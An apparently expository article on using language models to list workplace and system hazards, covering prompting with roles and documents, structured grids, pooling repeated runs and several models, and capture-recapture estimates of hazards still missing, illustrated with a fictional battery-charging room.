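Many users begin a prompt with "You are a safety engineer". *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* recommends this, arguing that a role brings a set of priorities, but does not measure the effect. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that irrelevant details of a role can change a model's behaviour unpredictably, and warns that an expert role may lead users to trust the answer too much.

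There is better evidence for specific instructions. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as skipping a type of unsafe control action. The average score was 1.03 out of 2 without extra instructions, 1.05 with general principles about being helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with 21 specific rules, such as "apply all four types". The researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide, which may have favoured the rules.

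Roles may be more useful for adding points of view than expertise. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, started with roles such as developer, user and regulator. A model playing each role named other people whom the AI system affected, and those people became new roles, until the process produced nobody new or reached a limit. Connected in a network, the simulated people then discussed the risks of a companion chatbot, mostly with others in related roles.

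The risks listed by the network of agents scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty, on a five-point scale, than those from a single model, and were just as plausible. Other set-ups with several agents scored only about half a point lower than the network, so using several roles probably accounts for roughly half of the gain.

The researchers also gave teams of young chatbot users a list of risks to start from. Teams given the agents' list went on to name more risks than teams given a list from AI practitioners. Finding new risks doesn't show that the lists were close to complete. But for the battery room, asking the AI system to answer as a fire officer seems more likely to bring up the exit than asking it again to answer as an engineer.

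### Supplying documents

Documents can fill gaps in what a model knows about a site, and they clearly raised coverage in the tests on aircraft engines and the practice banking application.

When there are too many documents for one prompt, software usually searches them for passages that resemble the request. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* points out that this search selects for relevance, not coverage, so later steps can't recover what it misses. A search for "battery charging hazards" will return pages on hydrogen but may miss the fire plan, which mentions the exit and not batteries.

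In Fraunhofer's tool, the model first writes an imaginary document, and the software then looks for real passages that resemble it. This can find relevant passages that use different words. But if the imaginary document leaves out exits, the search will probably miss them too. Searching separately for each group of hazards should reduce this problem.

Giving the model documents is now more common than relying on prompts alone. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of the field, counted 29 papers on FMEA. Twelve mainly used a searchable database or a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, and five mainly used prompts. The review also describes a move from single prompts to systems with several steps.

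### Giving each part its own request

Splitting the task keeps common hazards in one part of a system from crowding out rare ones in another. It also leaves an empty cell for any part with no answer.

The simplest version gives the model one small task at a time. The Chemical Engineer's *AI’s Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes HAZOP.AI, a tool that works in separate steps with an independent check on the results. A week of adjusting the instructions greatly improved the answers, but the tool still sometimes produced failure modes that were not credible.

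Fulford and colleagues used a more elaborate version in their HAZOP of portable drinking-water equipment for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They combined requests in several steps, written-out reasoning, worked examples and "atom of thought", which breaks a problem into small questions that the model can answer separately. They present the method as support for the early stages of hazard identification and say that caution is still necessary. Because they used the four techniques together, it would be hard to attribute a good result to any one of them.

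Splitting can also reveal hazards that arise when two things happen together, which engineering lists often omit. In *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a program broke instructions for household robots into parts and looked up each part's physical properties in a set of rules written by experts. A model then worked out how the properties could combine. For "deliver hot soup while a child is playing", it reasoned that the robot might stop suddenly to avoid the child and spill the soup on them.

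The method turned 48 situations into 365 hazard scenarios. Human reviewers and a judging model both rated these scenarios above those from a plain prompt and those from a prompt that asked for step-by-step physical reasoning. But the method depends on the experts' rules, and could easily miss a danger that involves a property the experts left out.

### A slot for every command

Constitutional Meta-STPA (Tetteh and colleagues, July 2026) leaves less of the structure to the model. The model first lists the possible losses, the hazards, and which people or machines give which commands. The program creates four slots for every command, one for each way a command can be unsafe, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Each request starts without the earlier conversation, so mistakes from one step are less likely to affect the next.

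When asked how the charger's command to supply current could be unsafe, a model answering freely might mention only overcharging, but the slots would make it consider the other ways as well.

When Claude Opus 4.8 used the tool to analyse the tool itself, it listed 39 commands, which gave 156 slots. It filled all 156 and marked none as not applicable. The researchers acknowledge that the program guarantees an entry in every slot. Some entries could be padding, and no independent safety engineers have scored them.

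The researchers also ran ordinary STPA on an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, using models from five companies. The table gives averages per system. The number of commands is the number of slots divided by four.

| Model | Slots | Commands the model had listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101 | 25 |
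| Claude Sonnet 4 | 183 | 46 |

All five models had the same descriptions and rules, yet one analysis was about four times as long as another. The variation comes from how the model lists the commands, the one relevant step that the program does not control. Claude may have split some commands too finely, so its analysis was not necessarily four times as complete. But a reader of GPT-4o's analysis would have seen every slot dealt with and no sign of the commands missing from its list.

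### What a grid leaves out

A grid guarantees that somebody or something visits each cell. It does not guarantee that the cells cover the system.

Errors in the rows also multiply. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* used a program to combine every sensor, controller and actuator (a part that acts on the world, such as a valve) with every type of unsafe action, which raised the number of scenarios from 4 to 111 per patent. But if the model has found 81% of each kind of component, the recall after checking in the earlier table, and the misses are independent, the grid will contain only about 54% of the true combinations (0.814³).

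A grid based on the equipment in the battery room might begin with air flow and charging current. The table shows part of such a grid, with invented entries, after the manager has added "surroundings".

| | "No" | "More" | "Other than" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air flow | Fan stops and hydrogen builds up | Draught spreads acid mist | Fan blows gas into the office |
| Charging current | Truck stops halfway up a ramp | Overcharging produces gas | Wrong charger for the battery |
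| Surroundings | No clear exit, because trucks block it | More traffic past the door than planned | Acid runs into a drain, not a tray |

Without the bottom row, the grid covers the ventilation failure and has no empty cells, but nothing in it points to the blocked exit, because the exit is not part of the charging equipment. Even with the bottom row, combining "no" with "surroundings" only hints at the exit. A row for "escape routes" would be more reliable.

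The columns can have gaps too. In a presentation for HSE, Chambers (2025) gives an example HAZOP for a factory vehicle that steers by AI, with "misinterpretation" added as a guide word to identify that the vehicle could mistake a reflective floor for open space. The traditional guide words would not obviously lead a team to this failure, since the sensor may be working and sending the usual amount of data.

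Somebody still has to think of each row or guide word, so a grid moves the problem of missing items from the hazards to the headings. This is an improvement because a person can check twenty headings much more carefully than several hundred hazards.

### A sequence to try

Nobody has tested the following sequence as a whole, but each step addresses a weakness that appeared in the studies above.

1. Write a short description that names the parts, people, activities and places. Have the model restate it, and have somebody who knows the site correct the result.
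2. Ask for a free list of hazards without setting a number, and put it aside.
3. Ask for the rows of a grid from several angles, such as equipment, people, stages of work, emergencies and surroundings. If a hazard on the free list fits none of the rows, add one for it.
4. Make a separate request for each row, or for each cell if the system is dangerous enough to justify the time. Include the description but not the hazards from other rows. Set no minimum, and let the model answer "does not apply" if it gives a reason.
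5. Ask about pairs of rows that could cause trouble together, such as a failed fan and a late shift change.
6. Merge the duplicates, and leave the deletion of doubtful items to somebody who knows the site.

The requests cost little. In the HAZOP test by Lee and colleagues, the cheapest model wrote a whole worksheet for about one cent. The limit is how much time people have to check the results, so it makes sense to start with whole rows and split only those that produce serious hazards.

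Several signs suggest that the process is going wrong:

- **The model hardly ever answers "does not apply".** It may be padding. Adding a row that can't apply, such as "lithium cells" in the battery room, is a quick test.
- **An empty cell has no reason.** In the tests by Tetteh and colleagues, eight of DeepSeek's answers were unusable, for example because they broke off, and the program recorded those slots as not applicable. Such cells need another request.
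- **The hazards would suit any warehouse.** The model is probably not using the description, or the description says too little.
- **Two models suggest very different numbers of rows.** Somebody should compare the rows before either model fills them in.
- **A walk around the site turns up a hazard that fits no cell.** The grid needs a new row, and other hazards of the same kind are probably missing too.

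## Pooling repeated runs and several models

Even with a good prompt, a model gives a somewhat different list in each run. Pooling these lists recovers some of the hazards that a single list leaves out. Pooling works well for hazards the model lists occasionally, but badly for those it almost never lists.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Suppose a model lists a certain hazard with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent. Every one of $n$ runs will miss the hazard with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one run lists it is

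$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance of listing the hazard in one run | 3 runs | 10 runs | 50 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% | 299 |

In the fictional battery-charging room, suppose a model has a 90% chance of listing each of ten hazards, a 50% chance for each of five others, 10% for each of three and 1% for each of the last two. One run lists 11.8 of the 20 on average, ten pooled runs list 17.1, and a hundred list 19.3. The first nine extra runs add about five hazards, and the next ninety add about two.

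Real lists level off similarly. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o questions with a known set of right answers, such as the countries of North America. They asked for as many answers as possible and repeated the request until they had enough. The first 50 answers covered 90% of the right ones, and 1,000 answers covered 94%.

Changing the request can help more than repeating it many times. At the rates in the invented battery-room tests, the manager would need to run the plain request about 22 times to match one request that asked only for emergency hazards.

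For the same reason, it is better to spread runs over several wordings. If a hazard never appears under one wording but appears half the time under another, ten runs of the first wording will miss it. Five runs of each have a 97% chance of finding it, and the manager doesn't need to know in advance which wording is better.

### Separate runs or one growing list

A user who wants many answers can collect them from separate runs, ask for one long list, or ask for one answer at a time while the model can see the earlier ones. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) compared all three in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, using five Qwen3 models and a set of school maths problems. Each problem had one right answer but several ways of reaching it. They measured variety by counting the different calculation steps in a set of solutions. The table averages their results over the five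 models.

| Method | Usable solutions per problem | Steps that were distinct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 4.7 | 36% | 91% |
| One list | 3.1 | 61% | 87% |
| One at a time, with earlier solutions in view | 4.8 | 63% | 85% |

The figure for one list looks slightly better than it should, because a set of three solutions has fewer chances to repeat a step than a set of five. The one-at-a-time method produced as many solutions as the separate runs, so its higher variety is better evidence. Most of the lost accuracy came from one model that fell from 94% to 73% when it worked one solution at a time, and another that fell from 89% to 73% when it wrote a list. Elsewhere the loss was at most four points, and some of it may be due to the software failing to read an answer.

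Liu and colleagues found the same advantage on open-ended questions from real users. They collected 50 answers per question and used the model that did best overall with each kind of request. Asking for one answer at a time in separate runs gave 32 distinct answers on average, asking for two at a time gave 35, and asking for all possible answers gave 43. Their main score, which also takes quality into account, was 18.5%, 19.7% and 23.8% of the maximum, respectively. However, quality fell towards the end of long lists.

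These results suggest that seeing earlier items makes one long list more varied than the same number of separate answers, though it may also suppress hazards not yet listed. A model in a fresh run often repeats its most common answers, while a model that can already see those answers gives different ones.

These results may not apply directly to hazards, because a separate run in both studies gave only one or two answers, whereas a run for the battery room gives a whole list. Nobody seems to have compared ten fresh lists of 12 hazards with one list of 120. A long list goes beyond the model's usual answers, but it may stay on the subjects it started with. Several separate long lists are therefore a sensible compromise, since each can go beyond the usual answers and may start on different subjects.

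### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature makes both rare hazards and nonsense more likely. In the earlier example, a model's next item could begin with "hydrogen" (a logit of 5), "acid" (4) or "eye-rinsing" (1). If the model's vocabulary also contains 1,000 tokens that make no sense there, each with a logit of −6, then at a temperature of 1, "eye-rinsing" has a probability of 1.3% and the nonsense tokens have a combined probability of 1.2%. At a temperature of 2, "eye-rinsing" rises only to 2.3%, while the nonsense rises to 70%.

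Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found that across 14 models, many tokens that led to good answers ranked below tokens that led to bad ones, so no cut-off could keep all the good tokens and exclude the bad ones. They took an unfinished answer, tried different next tokens, let the model complete each version and had another model judge the results. Larger models did only slightly better.

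The losses also compound over a long answer. If a strict cut-off removes 10% of the good continuations at each of ten steps, only 35% of the good answers remain possible.

Some answers are so improbable that they will not appear at any permitted temperature. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports tests in which models should have spread their answers evenly over several options. More than 94% of calls gave the same option, and some gaps between logits exceeded 14. A gap of 14 makes one token about 1.2 million times as likely as another at temperature 1, and still about 1,100 times as likely at temperature 2.

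Many services ignore the temperature setting anyway. For *The One-Word Census* (2026), Parikh asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 everyday categories, such as trees or tools. When Parikh repeated the test at a requested temperature of 0, which should remove nearly all variation, the answers from 47 models varied as much as before. These included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

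### Asking for probabilities

Verbalized sampling gets more varied answers from a model through the prompt alone. The user asks for, say, five answers and the probability of each, and can also limit the request to answers with a probability below 10%.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, designed the method to counter the raters' preference for typical answers that models pick up in post-training. When all the answers are equally good, their theory gives

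$$p_{\text{after}} \propto p_{\text{before}}^{\,\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text and $\beta$ is how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If $\gamma$ is 2, a hazard that was a tenth as likely as another becomes a hundredth as likely. From ratings of equally correct answers, Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.6, so the preference appears to be real.

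In creative writing, verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly for one answer. Direct requests for a US state mostly produced California or Texas. When asked for states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities that closely matched how often each state occurs in a large collection of training text.

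That match is a drawback when listing hazards, because a model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would still give a low probability to a hazard people rarely write about.

The stated probabilities may also add little to an ordinary request for a list. Zhang and colleagues found that they helped in creative writing. But Liu and colleagues compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all answers, using questions with many right answers. With 50 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 90% of the known set and verbalized sampling covered 84%. On open-ended questions, the plain request scored 25% after 200 answers and verbalized sampling scored 20%. Llama 8B did about equally well with both methods on the known sets. A plain request for everything is therefore a reasonable default for a hazard list.

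### Training a model to give several answers

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for one correct answer, which encourages it to keep giving its most probable answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, instead rewarded a model for each correct answer in a set and required the answers to differ. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B in both ways and gave them descriptions of patients whose symptoms fitted several diagnoses.

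Thirty separate answers from the ordinary version contained about four different diagnoses on average, while ten sets of three from the new version contained about eight. The score for correct diagnoses in a set of three rose from 0.62 to 0.79, and the new version used 56% as many tokens. Asking the ordinary version for three diagnoses at once raised its score only to 0.67, so most of the gain came from the training.

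The new version's first answer was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinary version. Somebody who wants a single diagnosis would therefore prefer the ordinary version, but a hazard analyst cares more about the whole set of answers.

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can choose one that gives more varied answers. A high score on ordinary tests is a poor guide to that choice. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and found that neither accuracy nor size reliably predicted how varied a model's correct answers were.

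### What a second model adds

A second model can find hazards that the first almost never lists, provided it misses different ones. If each model misses a share $q$ of the hazards and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

The table shows what happens when each model misses 40%.

| Correlation between misses | Both models miss | Recall of the pooled list | First model's misses that the second finds |
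|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 78% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 72% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this kind of correlation between the errors of 15 models and found that it averaged 0.46 on a mostly easy mix of questions and 0.38 on harder ones. If omissions from hazard lists are similarly correlated, a second model would find about a third of what the first one missed.

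Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models overstate how much a large pool helps. Chen calculated from such correlations that 67 models would all fail on 2.3% of a set of maths problems, but they all failed on 5.2%. That was only 17 problems, so the true figure is uncertain, but the models evidently all fail on some problems for a common reason. If models all omitted a hazard for such a reason, a team would not find it by adding more models.

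Chen also found that a system that picks one model's answer rarely beats the best single model, because it's hard to tell which model is right. Pooling avoids this choice by keeping every hazard the models list, but reviewers then have to work out which ones are real.

Adding a better second model may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. One model from Google and one from Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

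Choosing models from different developers is still worthwhile. In Chen's tests, errors correlated slightly more within a company's family of models than between families (0.53 versus 0.46 on the easier mixture, and 0.40 versus 0.38 on the harder questions).

### How alike models' answers are

The best-known evidence that models produce similar ideas is weaker than it looks. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 25 models to 100 open-ended requests and used software to score the answers' similarity in meaning. Average scores between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Among answers from a single model, the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. They warn that combining models may add little variety.

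In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) scored pairs of different ideas on the same scale. For example, one text might compare time to a river and another to a thief, but both are short metaphors about time. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do converge, though less than the raw scores suggest.

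Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. About 80% compared time to a river, and 36 other comparisons also appeared. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors, which is another reason to ask for lists.

Parikh's census counts one-word answers instead of using similarity scores. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the models' answers. Oak made up 95% of their answers for trees, whereas only 31% of people name it first. Across 20 categories with human data, the most common answer made up 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's. The human figures come from US students around 2004, and answers from a broader group would probably vary more.

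Models almost never give some answers that are common among people. When naming fruits, 14% of people name orange first, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were orange. If hazards follow this pattern, a pool of models could miss something that many people would think of immediately, and a list from one person who knows the site could add more than another model would.

Models still give many of the same answers when asked for unusual ones. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 kinds instead of 4, but durian made up 44% of the answers and the top three fruits made up 84%. A request for "unusual hazards" may likewise produce the same few hazards across models.

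Turning off reasoning may be a better source of variety. Of the 25 models that allowed this, 22 gave less conventional answers without it. But less conventional models can also make more mistakes. Nearly a third of the answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 were unique to it, and only 15 of the 22 unique answers sampled were valid.

A one-word answer shows only the first item a model would list. Two models that both start with oak may then list quite different trees, so the census can't show how much two long hazard lists would overlap.

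### Dividing the work between models

Dividing a fixed number of answers among more models does not necessarily help. Liu and colleagues divided 50 answers among up to 18 models and found no improvement from using more than the best two. Each extra model meant fewer answers from the better ones. But when they picked models at random, the score rose from 21% with one model to 24% with ten, so using several models may help a team that doesn't know which one suits its task. These tests used only ten questions. A team that adds a second model's full list to the first does not face the same trade-off.

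No published study appears to report how many real hazards or security flaws a second model adds to the first one's list. In the closest security result, a single model, GPT-5, produced two threat lists for the practice bank from different documents, and merging them added only four flaws to the better list. Pooling the two English hospital teams' lists added about 33 failures to either team's 50. Two models may be more alike than two teams, so a manager should count the new, confirmed hazards from the second model before paying for a third.

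### People who remember separately

Psychologists have compared groups of people who remember a list together with the same number of people who remember it alone and then pool their answers. A group remembers more than one person does, but usually less than the pooled individuals. This effect, called collaborative inhibition, probably has much the same cause as part-list cuing. Hearing other people's items disrupts the order in which a person would have remembered their own.

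Most of these experiments used word lists or stories, but they suggest that members of a hazard team should each write a list before the meeting. Discussion is more useful afterwards, when people can catch each other's mistakes and ask about items they don't understand.

Seeing another model's list may not block a model's memory as it would a person's, because earlier items seem to help a model find related ones. But if that list has nothing on emergencies, the second model may follow its headings and leave them out too, which is a reason to keep models apart at first. One way to keep the lists independent and still use earlier items as prompts is to collect the lists separately, merge them, and then show each model the merged list and ask what is missing. Nobody has tested this sequence on hazards.

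### Merging without losing hazards

Merging similar answers can undo much of what pooling gains. Liu and colleagues used a common procedure in which software goes through the answers in order and discards any that seems to mean the same as one it has already kept. The program that judged whether two answers matched agreed with people 79% of the time in its developers' test and 88% of the time on another 100 pairs.

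Even a much better program would lose hazards, because it compares each new item with many others and a single false match removes it. Suppose the list already contains 50 hazards and the program has a 1% chance of wrongly matching a new one with each of them. If the errors are independent, the new hazard has only about a 60% chance of staying on the list (0.99⁵⁰).

The results from Schaeffer and colleagues show why a simple similarity threshold is risky. Software that merged every pair scoring above 0.8 would have merged at least a fifth of the pairs that expressed different ideas. In the battery room, "ventilation fails" and "no alarm when ventilation fails" share most of their words but need different fixes, a better fan for the first and an alarm for the second.

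When the software wrongly merges two different hazards, the one that fewer runs listed is more likely to be lost. If eight of ten runs list hydrogen, the software gets eight wordings of it and will probably keep at least one, but if only one run lists the blocked exit, a single wrong match removes it. The opposite mistake, leaving two versions of one hazard on the list, takes up only a minute or so of a reviewer's time.

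It is safer for the software to group likely duplicates and keep every original wording, so that someone who knows the site can split a bad group. Comparing items only within the same part of the system also reduces the risk of bad groups, because there are fewer pairs to compare. A list of 200 items has 19,900 possible pairs, but if the items are split evenly across ten parts, only 1,900 pairs remain.

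### The cost of keeping everything

Pooling also collects errors. Real hazards recur from run to run, and the repeats of each merge into one item, but wrong items may differ each time. Suppose each run for the battery room adds two wrong items that no other run repeats. One run has 11.8 real hazards and a precision of 86%. Ten runs have 17.1 real hazards and 20 wrong items, a precision of 46%. At three minutes an item, the review would grow from about 40 minutes to nearly two hours.

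A team could save that time by keeping only the items that appear in at least two of the ten runs. In this example, the rule removes all 20 wrong items and leaves 15.7 real hazards, but almost all the real hazards it removes are rare ones. On average, the ten runs found 2.1 of the five hazards with a 10% or 1% chance of appearing, and the rule keeps only 0.8 of them. The rule also removes only errors that appear in a single run, and all 25 runs in Snyk's test reported the same flaw that could not exist.

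How often an item appears is therefore more useful for deciding what to review first than what to delete. The reviewer can go quickly through items that appear in several runs, checking for mistakes the runs share. Among items that appear only once, the reviewer can start with those that would cause the most harm if real. For example, a blocked exit is worth three minutes of review even if it appears in only one run in ten.

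## Estimating what is still missing and reviewing the list

Once a team has pooled its lists and removed the duplicates, it has to decide whether to keep looking for hazards. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. Their method also works for hazards, but it can give badly wrong estimates when all the lists come from one model.

### Two lists and their overlap

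Biologists catch some fish, tag them, put them back and later catch some more. If half of the second catch have tags, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake. This method is known as capture-recapture. In a hazard study, one list supplies the tags and another serves as the second catch. If the lists contain $N_1$ and $N_2$ hazards and share $N_{12}$ of them, the estimated total is

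$$\hat{N} = \frac{N_1 \times N_2}{N_{12}}$$

If two lists of 20 and 30 hazards have 15 in common, the estimated total is 40 hazards. The two lists contain 35 different hazards between them, so about five are probably missing from both.

Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's list as a sample. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes this history and gives Chapman's version of the formula, $(N_1+1)(N_2+1)/(N_{12}+1) - 1$, which still gives an estimate when the lists have no items in common.

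The formula assumes that the lists are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. If some hazards are obvious, both lists will contain them, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Overlooking matches makes it too high. The two English hospital teams each listed 50 failures and shared 17, which gives an estimate of 147. But some broad failures on one list covered several narrow ones on the other. If a more lenient scorer had matched 25, the estimate would have been 100.

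### Two contractors with the same requirements

In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) applied the formula to a real defence project. The UK Ministry of Defence was paying two competing contractors to assess equipment for a land vehicle. Both worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and each kept a log of hazards. An independent safety auditor compared the logs halfway through the assessment. A second auditor, who had not seen the first one's results, compared them again at the end.

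The auditors had to judge which hazards matched, and their comparisons fell into four classes:

- Some hazards had equivalent wording and meaning.
- Some had different wording but clearly the same meaning, such as "exposure to excessive noise" and "high audible noise level". Even here, the second phrase could also cover the danger of an enemy hearing the vehicle.
- Some matched one to many. One contractor wrote "human error" where the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications. These took the most effort to match.
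- Some had no match. Only the first contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the second listed inadequate ventilation.

The customer dropped some optional features during the project, so the table gives the mid-point figures with and without them.

| | Mid-point, all features | Mid-point, without dropped features | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contractor's hazards | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Second contractor's hazards | 40 | 33 | 41 |
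| On both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 83.6 | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated share each contractor found | 48–55% | 49–67% | 85–88% |

Caseley and colleagues plausibly suggest that the contractors' work had matured by the end, but the final estimate of 46.9 hazards is lower than the 56 the contractors had already listed between them at the mid-point. The contractors may have merged or removed some hazards, or the second auditor may have matched hazards more generously. If that auditor had rejected five of the 35 matches, the estimated total would have been 54.7, and the estimated number missing from both lists would have risen from about one to nearly four.

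The contractors' staff had similar experience, used similar methods and spent almost the same time on three related safety tasks (344 and 350 hours). Caseley and colleagues count these similarities as reasons for confidence. The similarities make the comparison fairer, but they also make it more likely that both contractors missed the same hazards, which would make the estimate too low.

The unmatched hazards were useful whatever the true total, because the ministry could tell the winning contractor about some that it might have missed. Differences between the designs explained some of the unmatched hazards. The contractors gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 matched hazards, and one contractor rated two hazards negligible that the other rated catastrophic. Most of the disagreements had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials.

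### Estimates from repeated runs

With more than two lists, a team can use the Chao2 estimator. If $m$ runs produce $S$ different hazards, of which $Q_1$ appear in exactly one run and $Q_2$ in exactly two, the estimate is

$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{m-1}{m} \times \frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}$$

A hazard that appears in only one run was nearly missed. If there are many of these compared with hazards that appear in exactly two runs, others probably did not appear in any run.

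Suppose five runs for the fictional battery-charging room produce 16 different hazards, three of which appear in one run and two in two runs. The estimate is

$$16 + \frac{4}{5} \times \frac{3^2}{2 \times 2} = 17.8$$

The reference list has 20 hazards. The five runs found every hazard in four of the groups and none of the four in the emergency group. The estimate suggests that more runs like these would find about two more hazards, but the model has already listed everything in the groups it covers. No estimator can infer from these runs a group that the model never mentioned.

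Two similar lists are even more misleading. If two lists of 12 hazards share 11, the two-list formula estimates a total of 12 × 12 / 11 = 13.1. Together the lists contain 13 different hazards, so the combined list looks practically complete even though seven are missing. The runs agree partly because they leave out the same hazards.

*Knowing when to stop* (2025) applies Chao's estimators to catalogues of Latin chant and explains that these estimators give a lower bound on the number of unseen items. The manager should therefore read 17.8 as "at least about 18", not as a best guess.

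The same limit applies to real security scans. Wu and colleagues at IBM used Chao2 on their ten scans of the image library Pillow. The scans had reported 243 different findings and the estimated total was about 302, so they had produced roughly 80% of what the set-up could report. On average, the second scan added 32 findings and the third added 18. The researchers warn that 302 is not an estimate of Pillow's flaws, because it covers only the places in the code that their software passed to the model.

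Their test on the encryption library wolfSSL roughly checks the two-list formula against a known total. The old version they scanned had 64 flaws that its developers later disclosed. IBM's tool found 35 of these using two models. Three other AI scanners found at least 22 between them, including eight that IBM's tool missed, so the overlap was at least 14. The formula gives a total of at most 35 × 22 / 14 = 55, and less if the other scanners found more than 22. The estimate falls short of 64 because all the scanners missed the same 21 flaws, four of them in files that none of the scanners could read.

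A list made in a different way can correct this kind of error. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) estimated how many actions by AI agents were missing from incomplete logs. When the estimate used two logs that lost records in the same outages, its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. When it also used a record of the system's final state, the interval contained the true number in 269 of them. (Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data.) In simulations where some types of action were more likely to go unrecorded than others, the estimates could also be badly wrong even though their intervals were barely wider than usual, so a narrow interval doesn't show that an estimate is accurate.

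For the battery room, a different kind of list could come from somebody who walks around the site without having seen the model's list. Suppose this person lists ten hazards, eight of which are among the model's 16, plus the blocked exit and the missing eye-rinsing station. The estimate is now 16 × 10 / 8 = 20, which is correct because the person found half of the emergency hazards and half of the others. Somebody who noticed only electrical and chemical hazards would have produced another estimate that was too low.

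### Whether another run is worth it

A quick way to estimate how much of another run will be new is to divide the number of items that have appeared only once, $f_1$, by the total number of items listed, including repeats, $n$. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) uses the same calculation to estimate how much of a model's range of answers a sample has covered. If the five battery-room runs list 12 hazards each, three of the 60 items appear only once, so about 5% of the next list, or 0.6 of a hazard, should be new.

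This number depends heavily on how duplicates are merged. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found that when software grouped items by shared words and applied a strict threshold, almost every item seemed new and the supply looked endless. On a hazard list, the same method would count "fan fails" and "ventilation stops working" as separate hazards because they share no words.

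A few runs are also a small sample. McCabe and colleagues calculate that ten answers will probably miss at least one kind if there are more than four kinds and a few are much more common than the rest.

### How many theorems a model could name

Researchers have used similar estimates to gauge how much of a model's knowledge is missing from its answers. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked models for 20 mathematical theorems at a time and repeated the request 30,000 times. They checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and merged different names for the same theorem. The table shows four of the nine models and counts only answers whose names include the word "theorem".

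| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share named |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o but has a lower estimated total, because fewer of the theorems it named appeared only rarely in its answers. In a similar test on diseases, Llama 3 70B named 1,777 of an estimated 7,564.

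The method extends a formula that statisticians developed to estimate how many butterfly species had not yet been caught. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) describes how the naturalist Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times and so on. The formula alternately adds and subtracts these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …), which gives an estimate of 75 new species in another two years of trapping.

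Predictions further ahead are much less certain. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that the furthest reliable prediction, measured in multiples of the original sample, grows only with the logarithm of the sample's size. Li and colleagues tested their estimates by hiding some of the answers and predicting what those would add. The predictions were accurate, but they extended ahead by at most three times the sample, while the totals in the table extend ahead by 100 times. The natural logarithm of their 600,000 requested theorems is about 13, so the totals are probably well beyond what the theory supports.

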